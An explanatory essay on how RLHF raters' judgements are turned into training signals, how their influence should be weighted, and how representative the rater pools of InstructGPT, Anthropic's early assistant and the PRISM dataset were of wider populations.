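# Can the Values of RLHF Raters Represent a Population, and How Should Their Judgements Be Weighted?

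## How raters' judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Before RLHF, the model learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. This gives it fluency and a great deal of knowledge, but it also reproduces whatever the writing contained, including false and abusive passages. RLHF uses human judgements because almost anyone can read two answers and pick the better one, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question.

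Raters, the people who choose between responses, are also called annotators, labelers, evaluators or crowdworkers in the research literature. They are far fewer than the people who later use the model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors produced the data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Using such a small group raises the questions of whether it can represent a wider population and how much each member's judgements should count.

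Companies still use human comparisons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the technical document accompanying the model's July 2026 release) lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers the company engages through outside platforms. Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the exact balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. Outsiders have to reason from research datasets and the papers a few companies have published.

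### From a comparison to a trained model

The process starts with a prompt, the text a model has to respond to, such as a question, a request for a poem or a half-finished conversation. Developers have a model generate two or more candidate answers to each prompt. They prefer to use the model in training or a closely related one because, according to Lambert, preference data work better when the answers resemble what the model in training writes. A rater reads the candidates and marks one as better. One rater's judgement about two answers to a prompt is a comparison, and all the comparisons together are the preference data. Some interfaces collect more detail, such as a position on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers often reduce this to a choice between A and B before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

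No rater will ever see most of the answers a model can produce, so the developers need some way to extend the comparisons to new cases. For this they train a reward model, often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

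$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, $\theta$, until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The penalty, or loss, for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1.

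In the last step the language model itself changes. Researchers call it the policy at this stage, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Left to itself this would push the policy towards strange texts for which the scores are unreliable, so the objective includes a penalty for distance from the starting model:

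$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old one times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is small, a modest gap in scores becomes a large gap in behaviour. At $\beta=0.1$, for example, a lead of half a point multiplies the odds of the leading answer by about 150. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that treats RLHF as a kind of voting, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude that a slight error in combining raters' judgements can grow large in the finished model.

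*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The ideal policy and the score determine each other, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, so the score can be written as $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus that term. The term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's, which leaves the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's own probabilities inside it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) simplifies training but leaves open how much each rater's judgement should count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that the method replaces an explicit score with an implicit one and does not supply "a theory of whose preferences count".

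### One vote per comparison, or one vote per person

Suppose that rater $i$ has made $n_i$ comparisons, and put a rater weight $w_i$ in front of them. With $y^{+}$ for the answer the rater chose and $y^{-}$ for the other, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_i w_i\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_{ij},y^{+}_{ij})-r_\theta(x_{ij},y^{-}_{ij})\big)$$

The textbook loss, as Halpern and colleagues write it, is an unweighted sum over comparisons with no term for the rater, which is equivalent to setting $w_i=1$ for every rater $i$. Every comparison counts equally, so a rater's influence grows in proportion to the number of comparisons they make. In general, rater $i$'s share of the total weight is $w_i n_i / \sum_j w_j n_j$, where $n_i$ is the number of comparisons they made.

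Suppose that in a pool of 400 comparisons, one rater makes 200 and twenty others make 10 each. With $w_i=1$, the prolific rater has half the total weight and each of the others has one fortieth. With $w_i=1/n_i$, each of the prolific rater's comparisons counts for 1/200 and each of the others' for 1/10. Every rater then has a total weight of 1, and the prolific rater's share falls to 1/21, just under 5%.

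The difference also affects the scores. Suppose every pair contains a blunt answer and a tactful one, the prolific rater always picks the tactful answer, and the twenty others always pick the blunt one. If a reward model registers only this feature, its predicted probability that the blunt answer is preferred will match that answer's weighted share of choices. With $w_i=1$ the two styles score the same, even though twenty of the twenty-one raters prefer bluntness, and training leaves the balance between them unchanged. With $w_i=1/n_i$ the blunt answer gets 20/21 of the weighted choices and scores $\log 20$, or about three points, higher than the tactful one.

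How much prolific raters skew the results in a real pool depends on whether they judge differently from the rest, and they may not. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) summarised its raters' responses in two ways, once weighting every item equally and once weighting each item by $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of items that its rater contributed to the category. The two versions differed by less than one point per category. However, this result covers only averages in one dataset, and a pool with a single very active dissenter could easily produce a larger difference.

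Giving each rater equal weight also increases the influence of occasional raters' mistakes, because somebody who made one hasty comparison now counts as much as somebody who made 200 careful ones. A research team can avoid this trade-off by asking everyone for the same number of judgements. *Whose Preferences?* (2024), a study of people's judgements about fairness, collected new data to control each rater's influence, because an earlier dataset had not required equal numbers of labels. The researchers then merged the two datasets to train better classifiers, but lost the information on raters' education and LGBTQ+ identity, which the older dataset lacked.

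Weighting by $1/n_i$ also requires data that links each comparison to the rater who made it, though a pseudonymous code is enough. Nobody can calculate $n_i$ from a dataset that lacks these identifiers or contains only the average of several raters' replies.

Judgements can be weighted by ranking or by training example, as well as by person or comparison. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons, and averaged the loss within each ranking. A long ranking therefore counted no more than a short one, but raters who completed more rankings still had more influence. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights training examples in reward modelling to train specialised models from mixed data, rather than to equalise raters' influence.

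A rater's influence on the model depends on how well the model already predicts their choices, as well as on their weight in the loss. Rafailov and colleagues show that in DPO, a comparison changes the model more when the model more strongly favours the answer the rater rejected. The reward-model loss has the same property. Each comparison from a dissenter therefore has more effect than one from a rater whose choices the model already predicts, though in a simple case like the blunt and tactful answers, the majority's larger total weight still determines the model's final preference.

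### People, prompts, answers and the rule that combines them

Giving twenty-one people equal votes does not make them representative of anyone else. Even a perfectly representative sample of people would solve only part of the problem, because the prompts, the candidate answers and the aggregation rule (the method that combines many people's judgements into one ranking) can each be unrepresentative.

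*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares RLHF with an election. In standard voting theory, every voter ranks all the candidates on a fixed list. In RLHF, each rater sees a small subset of the possible answers, often to hand-picked prompts, and nothing guarantees which raters judge which answers. This lack of a guarantee limits what rater weights can do. If only one of the twenty-one raters judges the prompts about religion, that person's choices are the only direct evidence on religious questions, whether their share of the total weight is 1/2 or 1/21.

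A few people can also supply many of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their prompts from customers and allowed no more than 200 per user ID, which kept any one customer from dominating the dataset. Such a cap does not affect who the raters are.

The candidate answers limit what a rater can express. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. A rater who wants advice that considers the user's extended family cannot choose it if every candidate considers only the user. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding paraphrases of an answer already in the set can change the learned scores even when no rater's preferences have changed.

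The aggregation rule is the hardest of the four to see. Fitting one score to conflicting judgements applies a rule whether or not the developers chose it, and under idealised conditions that rule gives the same ranking as the Borda count, an old voting method. Preparing the data can apply another rule. Halpern and colleagues describe the widespread practice of keeping only the majority's choice on each pair. If three of five raters prefer answer A to answer B, fitting all five judgements gives A a 60% probability of being preferred and a score about 0.4 higher than B's. If only the majority's choice is kept, the data show a preference for A and omit the two raters who disagreed.

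*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five raters judged each pair of responses on a scale with seven preference options. The researchers dropped the 22% of samples on which raters disagreed and the overall preference came to zero. A pair could be excluded because two raters slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. The researchers reasoned that a near-zero average signals low confidence and would add noise. That is sensible for a question about code. On a moral or political question, however, raters may split because the public does, and the procedure then removes the pairs on which the make-up of the rater pool would have made a difference.

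Dai and Fleisig trace such choices to the field's almost exclusive focus on one of the two problems in learning a reward model. Researchers have studied how to extend known preferences to new answers, but rarely how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. This does little harm as long as disagreement is mostly error.

Writers on RLHF tend to conflate two standards for a pool of raters, diversity and representativeness. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne (2026) calls a pool diverse if it contains a wide range of relevant differences, and representative if its membership roughly matches the make-up of the actual population. If a religious minority forms 2% of a country's adults, a representative pool of 100 raters has two members of that minority, which is too few to learn much from. A pool that aims at diversity might have fifteen, who would give a much better picture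 of what offends or helps people like them. But if all votes count equally, those fifteen hold 15% of the weight, more than seven times the minority's share of the adult population. The diverse pool can still represent the country on this characteristic if someone adjusts the raters' weights.

### What the raters are there to do

Whether a pool of raters should be representative depends on what its judgements are for. Coyne, at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles and finds that they are mixed together in published work, usually without comment.

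In the role Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them freely. In the evidence role, a rater's judgement gives the designers reason to believe something they did not know. It may concern a fact, such as whether the dose in a medical answer is right, or a community's views, such as whether its members find a word offensive. In the authority role, raters decide the matter. Their verdict gives the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, even where no correct answer exists. Coyne does not think a lone rater has this authority. It could only come from random or representative selection, as with a "mini-legislature", and probably also requires the designers to agree to be bound by the raters' verdict.

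Each role leads to a different pipeline, as the table shows.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy | Against the designers' own labels, or by agreement among raters | A single verdict usually suffices |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | Whether the answer is true, given what the rater knows | By agreement among raters | A single verdict usually suffices |
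| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Whether most people would find the answer offensive | Not by agreement, nor against the designers' labels | Keep the proportions for and against |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Whether the system should be able to give the answer | Not by agreement, nor against the designers' labels | By a fair rule; majority vote is the usual starting point |

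The column on checking shows where pipelines most easily go wrong. Agreement among raters is a reasonable test when a question has one right answer. But raters who are a good sample of a divided public will disagree, so a developer who removes the outliers discards part of what the sample was meant to measure.

How much weight the rater with 200 comparisons should have also depends on the raters' role. Under extension, there is no obvious objection to that person holding half the weight if he or she judges as the designers do, and dividing by $n_i$ would only discount reliable data. When raters provide evidence about facts, weights should presumably follow accuracy. Giving one person half the weight becomes hard to defend when raters stand for a community or hold authority over the outcome. Coyne adds that in these last two roles, a pool with a majority and a minority of very different preferences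 may also need weights by group.

Coyne regards extension and authority as inconsistent. Raters have authority only to the extent that they represent the public independently of the designers' wishes, but a pipeline for extension selects raters who agree with the designers, trains them on worked examples and overrides them when they deviate. Each step removes that independence. If a company recruited a sample to match the census, dropped the members who disagreed with its staff and presented the result as the public's choice, it would be misdescribing its process. Coyne's practical worry is that responsibility for the model's behaviour appears to pass to the raters in such cases, while the company keeps most of the control.

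The company writes the questions and pays the raters, so one might object that the raters are not independent anyway. Coyne replies that institutions can create bodies that then decide independently of them, as governments do with independent agencies. The comparison helps only partly, because an agency usually has a statute behind it, while a developer who dislikes what the raters decided can often run the exercise again.

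Other combinations cause less trouble. Evidence and authority can go together, just as people accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to be right and because jurors are chosen at random. Extension can include evidence when the designers want to follow the community's standards. Extension and authority conflict only when applied to the same question, so a developer can give raters different roles for different questions. Coyne would leave the assistant's tone to the designers, possibly with some evidence of what customers like, and treat medication doses as a matter of fact and offensive song lyrics as a matter of community standards. He would give raters authority over whether the assistant should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. He recommends a separate pipeline for each kind of judgement. Somebody must then decide how much each pipeline counts when a helpful answer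 is also offensive, and Coyne concedes that this decision raises the same choice between extension, evidence and authority.

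## Raters chosen by the company: InstructGPT and Anthropic's first assistant

In 2022, papers from OpenAI and Anthropic described the people who had rated answers for each company's early assistant. Neither company tried to match its raters to a population. OpenAI tested candidates and kept those whose judgements closely matched its researchers' own. Anthropic looked for people who wrote interesting conversations, and largely let them decide what counted as helpful.

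### OpenAI's screening tests

OpenAI found its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Candidates took four tests. They flagged prompts and answers that could arouse strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political material, and the researchers counted how often these flags matched their own. They ranked several answers to customers' prompts, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. They wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the replies from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

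Ouyang and colleagues set "soft" cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flagging and ranking tests and 6 out of 7 for the written replies, and made the final choice subjectively. They included the last test, a self-assessment, because they wanted a team that could collectively recognise offence in many communities, but the company could not legally hire by demographic group. The self-assessment measured only how confident candidates were in their own knowledge.

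A test of agreement with researchers cannot distinguish carelessness from a difference in values. Suppose the test has 100 items, 30 of which depend on contested values. A candidate who shares the researchers' values but makes careless mistakes on 20 items scores 80% and passes, while a careful candidate who disagrees with them on all 30 contested items scores 70% and fails. How often this happened at OpenAI depends on how many items were contested, but the flagging test covered political material, where differences in values are likely.

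After hiring the contractors, the researchers trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same person could rank the same two answers differently at each stage. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this influence: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They say the model was also shaped by OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts and were not a representative group. For most of the project, customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees, which tilted the group towards the company's own networks.

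Only 19 of the contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Ten identified as Southeast Asian and six as white, though respondents could choose more than one ethnicity. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of the respondents who gave a nationality, and Americans 17%. About three-quarters were under 35 and none was 65 or older. Seventeen of the 19 had a university degree. The team was international, but it did not resemble the American public or the world's population.

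Raters on this team agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, about the same as the 73% OpenAI had measured among researchers in an earlier text-summarisation project. To save money, the company collected only one contractor's judgement for most comparisons. A different rater on the team would therefore probably have given the opposite judgement in about one case in four, and the training data would not have shown the disagreement.

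OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of its training raters by hiring a second group from the same suppliers, without screening them, and keeping their judgements out of the training data. The new raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as often as the training raters did. OpenAI also divided the training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on.

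The small gap is good evidence that the model had not overfitted to individual raters. It is much weaker evidence about the public, because the new raters came from the same two suppliers and did the same kind of paid work. Most of the prompts were requests for text, ideas or information, and a large average improvement on these could hide disagreement about a few moral or political questions. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

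### Anthropic's most active raters

Anthropic's team began with American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, who had the site's "Masters" qualification. These workers talked with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the worse one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports that the roughly 20 most prolific workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed these workers' conversations for sophistication and variety and kept working with those they liked. These workers and freelancers from Upwork formed a group of about 30 "select" workers, who received the high-priority tasks. A wider pool of MTurk workers, used less regularly, mostly tried to provoke harmful replies.

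If 20 people supplied 80% of the data, each supplied 4% on average, or about 6,500 of the roughly 162,000 comparisons in the paper's three datasets. A survey of the select and general workers drew 143 replies. If the other 120 or so respondents supplied the remaining 20% of the data, they averaged less than 0.2% each. The pool changed during the project, so the true shares may have differed, but the imbalance was clearly large.

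Bai and colleagues did nothing to offset it in training. They kept only comparisons in which the worker had expressed more than the weakest available preference, and weighted them equally. The number of comparisons a worker made, and so the worker's influence, depended partly on how the company paid. The select group contained similar numbers of MTurk and Upwork workers, but MTurk workers were paid per task and Upwork workers by the hour. The MTurk workers took on more tasks, finished conversations faster and usually produced 80–85% of the select group's comparisons in a given week. Nobody had decided that their preferences mattered more, but the form of payment gave them, as a group, at least four times the influence of the Upwork workers.

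Of the 28 select workers who replied to the survey, 23 were aged 25 to 44 and none was over 54. One was Black and one Hispanic. The 115 general workers who replied were older, and ten were Black, but again only one was Hispanic. Nearly a fifth of the US population is Hispanic.

Bai and colleagues chose not to filter workers by their agreement with researchers or with one another. They guessed that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also be better judges, and writing was easy to spot-check. They tried having workers review each other's conversations, but found agreement a poor guide to quality. Choosing between replies became harder as conversations became more sophisticated. Workers who often discussed difficult topics therefore tended to get lower agreement scores, and filtering by agreement would have favoured people who kept to easy subjects.

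The researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time (random choice would give 50%). They describe this as poor compared with similar projects. But the reward model trained on the workers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This may be because much of the disagreement was random and partly cancelled out over many comparisons, although averaging cannot remove a preference that most workers share.

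The workers had more freedom than OpenAI's, but Anthropic still told them to reward honest answers, treat confident statistics with suspicion and expect the assistant to politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. The workers' country may also have influenced the model's answers. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, the trained model cited American law and American opinion polls. Bai and colleagues suggest that it focused on the US because US-based workers trained it in English.

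### The case for company-chosen raters

Defenders of screening mainly argue that inconsistent judgements make the model worse. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that poor or noisy feedback can significantly harm the trained model and describes keeping only raters who agree closely with experts. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says raters should be educated and have excellent English, because a mismatch between what researchers intend and what raters reward can teach the model unexpected behaviour. It presents InstructGPT's screening as a remedy.

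A small team is also easier to train. Ouyang and colleagues kept theirs small to communicate closely with people doing the work full-time. Such raters can learn to notice an invented fact or an ignored instruction, which a member of the public giving ten minutes to the task may miss. On ordinary requests, raters preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which has the same number of parameters, 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3 itself.

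Responsibility is also clearer when a company openly applies its own standards. In the role Coyne calls extension, raters only apply the company's judgement, so the company cannot present the model's behaviour as the public's choice. But this advantage depends on the company publishing its standards and its reasons for them, and Coyne finds that technical reports often give only some of the reasons for such design choices, or none.

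These are good reasons to train raters and check their work, but the two projects offer less support for selecting raters by agreement. OpenAI's unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more than the screened ones did, and Anthropic trained a useful assistant without selecting raters this way. The question remains open because neither project compared models trained on screened raters' judgements with models trained on unscreened raters' judgements. Still, the evidence that screening improves consistency is weaker than the surveys' emphasis on screening suggests.

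Neither team claimed to have found the right people to decide. Ouyang and colleagues described their work as showing that a model could be aligned with a specific group for a specific application. They acknowledged that a minority group's preferences might deserve extra weight when the text affects that group. Bai and colleagues wrote that researchers alone should not decide how assistants behave. They noted that private companies were making such decisions opaquely, under governance that gives power to people with a financial interest. They suggested that an independent organisation with legal, ethical and cultural expertise could build a shared preference dataset and give more of society a say in it.

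### Whose opinions the models expressed

The public's absence from the rater pool matters more if it changes what the models express. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, looked for such an effect with 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, read off the probability each model gave to every option, and compared the results with the answers of the whole sample and of 60 demographic groups. For two distributions of answers $D_1$ and $D_2$ over a set of questions $Q$, the similarity score is

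$$\mathcal{A}(D_1,D_2;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W\big(D_1(q),D_2(q)\big)}{N-1}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of options and $W$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much probability has to move, and how many options along, to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Suppose a group splits 60% to 40% on a yes-or-no question. A model that gives the majority's answer a probability of 99% scores 0.61, because 39% of the probability is in the wrong place, while a model that splits evenly scores 0.90. A model can therefore take a group's majority view on a question and still represent the group badly.

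The table gives scores for OpenAI's davinci, which had learned only from text, and text-davinci-003, which the company had also trained on human feedback.

| Group of respondents | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

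The feedback-trained model matched all four groups less well, but its match with conservatives and poorer people fell further. The order of the income groups also reversed, leaving text-davinci-003 closer to people with high incomes. Much of the overall drop probably came from overconfidence. The model typically gave one option a probability above 99%, including approval of Joe Biden, whereas real liberals disagree among themselves. Reinforcement learning can turn a modest lead in reward into near-certainty, so we would expect this kind of result when most raters lean one way, but other features of training could also have produced it.

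Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models resemble the InstructGPT raters in some respects, such as education. Every model represented people over 65 poorly, and the InstructGPT survey included none. But they warn against attributing the models' opinions to the raters, because OpenAI's production data and raters were not public. Human feedback also does not always change which groups a model resembles, since AI21's feedback-trained model stayed closest to much the same groups as models without such training. The published survey of InstructGPT's raters gives no figures for politics, income or religion, so nobody can check whether the raters match the models' closest groups on those characteristics. The screening, the instructions and the prompts may all have contributed to the models' opinions.

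The scores also come from models long since replaced, and a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it writes in conversation. The scores show that a feedback-trained assistant could move away from the views of large parts of the public while its raters judged it a great improvement, but they do not establish the size of the gap in a model released in 2026.

### Rater pools in 2025 and 2026

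Companies now recruit some raters for professional skills. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes Khaleda Khan, who graduated in late 2024, spent four to five months looking for entry-level media work in Canada, and then joined xAI as a trainer for its chatbot, Grok. A trained journalist may well be better at spotting an unsupported claim, but hiring by profession is another way of narrowing the pool of people who judge questions of value.

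OpenAI's contractor workforce has apparently grown far beyond the 40 people of 2022. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, summarises a September 2026 investigation by the news site 404 Media, which reported that OpenAI has thousands of contractors improving its models and that several had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Schwartz also gives a figure of 10,000, but takes it from a social media post. He does not specify whether the dismissed contractors had used AI to choose between answers or for other tasks, such as writing examples. If raters all submit the same chatbot's verdicts, recruiting them from different backgrounds does not add to the range of opinions collected.

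Developers also replace raters with AI openly. In AI feedback, a language model reads the prompt and the candidate answers and makes the judgement a person would otherwise make, at far lower cost. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes two kinds of prompt for a judge model. Under the first, the model acts as "an expert rater of harmful Assistant responses" and gives its overall judgement on whether a response is harmful. Under the second, it sees two answers to a question on the forum Reddit and predicts which one readers are more likely to upvote. The first prompt leaves the standard of harm to the judge model and whoever wrote the prompt. With the second, readers' votes could at least confirm or refute the prediction, though Reddit's readers are not the general public either.

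Describing a population in the prompt may not be enough to make a judge model represent it. Santurkar and colleagues tested a similar approach by telling models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups, such as Republicans or Jewish Americans. They tried three ways of describing the group and kept the best result for each question. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but the gain was usually similar for all groups, so the groups a model had represented worst were still represented less well than the others. Current models may do better, but a developer relying on one would still need answers from real members of each group to find out.

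To check whether a current model's raters resemble its users, an outsider would need to know how many raters there were, their characteristics, how they were selected, how many comparisons each made and what share of the judgements came from AI. Companies keep much of this private for leading commercial models, and the public learned the size of OpenAI's workforce from journalists. Without these details, nobody outside a company can reweight its raters' judgements to see whether the model would have learned something different.

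## Sampling to match a census: the PRISM dataset

PRISM is a dataset of ratings by 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries, and it includes much of the information about raters that companies keep private. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) links every rating to a pseudonymous code and a profile of the person who gave it. The researchers were concerned that a narrow, unrepresentative set of crowdworkers was steering models used by hundreds of millions of people. In the UK and the US, they tried to match their raters to the census.

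### What the raters did

The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and collected the data in November and December 2023. Raters first completed a survey about their background and their experience with language models. They wrote a few sentences about their own values, and a few more instructing an imaginary AI model how to behave. They also used sliders to rate the importance of various qualities in a model. Factual answers averaged 89 out of 100. Raters disagreed widely about how important it was for a model to reflect their own values or cultural perspectives, which averaged 54.

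Of the 1,500 raters, 1,396 talked with the models. The researchers asked each of them for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to the rater, and two about something controversial in the rater's community, culture or country. The rater wrote an opening message, and up to four of 21 models replied. The rater scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the interface stored as a number from 1 to 100 that the rater could not see. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation with two replies to each later message, and the rater scored those too. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies. PRISM gave its raters no guidelines on what makes a reply good, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had told theirs what to reward.

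Asking everyone for the same number of conversations also kept prolific raters from dominating. Nobody completed more than seven, less than 0.1% of the total, whereas Anthropic's most active workers had each supplied about 4% of the comparisons. Raters who held longer conversations still contributed more scores.

### How closely the samples matched the census

In quota sampling, a recruiter fills places from each group in proportion to that group's share of the population. Prolific offered such samples only for the UK and the US, matched them on age, ethnicity and gender, and required at least 300 people. Kirk and colleagues ordered 300 people in each country. Cyberattacks on their website interrupted some sessions, and Prolific gave those raters' places to other people. Many of the original raters came back to finish, and the researchers kept everyone, so the samples grew to 386 people in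 the US and about 340 in the UK.

Prolific also reassigns places that fill too slowly, such as those for people over 65, so ordering a matched sample does not guarantee getting one. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared their raters with recent census data. They included only raters who had given full details and completed equal numbers of each type of conversation, which left 283 people in the UK and 297 in the US. They also left out non-binary raters because the census data had no matching category. The UK sample matched fairly closely but had too few people over 65. The US sample had too many white people, too many middle-aged people, and too few people in a combined category that was largely Hispanic.

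The researchers then tried to improve the match by drawing 300 of their existing raters in each country to match combinations of the three characteristics. Some combinations were impossible to fill. Matching the census would have required 0.83 of a Black woman aged 18 to 24, and the pool had no Asian women aged 45 to 54. The rebalanced samples shrank to 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US, and some groups' shares still differed from the census by up to about seven percentage points. Kirk and colleagues point out that a smaller sample is also likely to be less representative in characteristics they hadn't matched, such as income, education and politics.

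Elsewhere, the researchers divided places among world regions and balanced men and women where they could, but Prolific's membership limited whom they could recruit. All 6,584 eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa, and 47 of the 50 raters born in the Middle East came from Israel. No rater lived in India or China. Almost half of the raters lived in the US or the UK, 65% were white, and only 31 were Muslim. In Coyne's terms, the international pool is diverse but not representative of the world. It is still broader in some respects than the earlier company pools. About 41% of PRISM's raters had no university degree, compared with 11% of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey.

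### Which groups raise which topics

The first of the paper's three case studies examines what people chose to talk about. Kirk and colleagues used software to group the opening messages by meaning. It sorted 70% of them into 22 topics and left the rest unassigned. For each group $g$ and topic $t$, they then calculated an over-representation factor:

$$\frac{N_{g,t}/N_t}{b_g}$$

Here $N_{g,t}$ is the number of messages on the topic from that group, $N_t$ is the number from everyone, and $b_g$ is the group's expected share. If women's expected share were 48% and they wrote 72% of the messages on a topic, their factor would be 1.5.

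The researchers also used regressions to separate the effects of gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity, religion and type of conversation on the topics people raised. With the type of conversation held constant, 11% of the coefficients were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, and Black raters asked less about climate change than white raters. People born in the US asked about abortion more than those born in any other region.

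Because of these differences, changing a rater's weight also changes the weight of the topics that rater brings up. If a developer gave older raters more influence, the training data would reflect more of their tastes and also contain more about elections and travel. But people from different groups often raised the same topics. The researchers found that 84% of small clusters of very similar messages were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists.

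Raters also disagreed about identical responses. One model answered the question about God with only "yes", and three raters scored it 71, 17 and 17. Three scores are little evidence, but they illustrate how choosing different raters could change the training data even if every rater asked the same questions.

### How model rankings change with the people asked

In the second case study, Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by the scores for their opening replies. They used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 raters, each of whom had completed equal numbers of the three types of conversation. They counted a gap of more than five points between two models in the same conversation as a win for the higher-scoring model, and any smaller gap as a tie. The average rater had seen only 14 of the models, so the researchers needed a method that could combine incomplete sets of judgements.

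PRISM scores models using Pairwise Rank Centrality, a method based on an imaginary person who moves from model to model indefinitely. At each step, the method picks a challenger at random, and the person switches to it with a probability equal to the share of contests it has won against the current model. A model's score is the proportion of time the person spends with it in the long run. With only two models, if A won 75% of its contests with B, the person would spend 75% of the time with A.

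The ranking depended on who took part. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only US raters counted. A small Llama model from Meta fell seven places among raters from Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven among those from Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but worse in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

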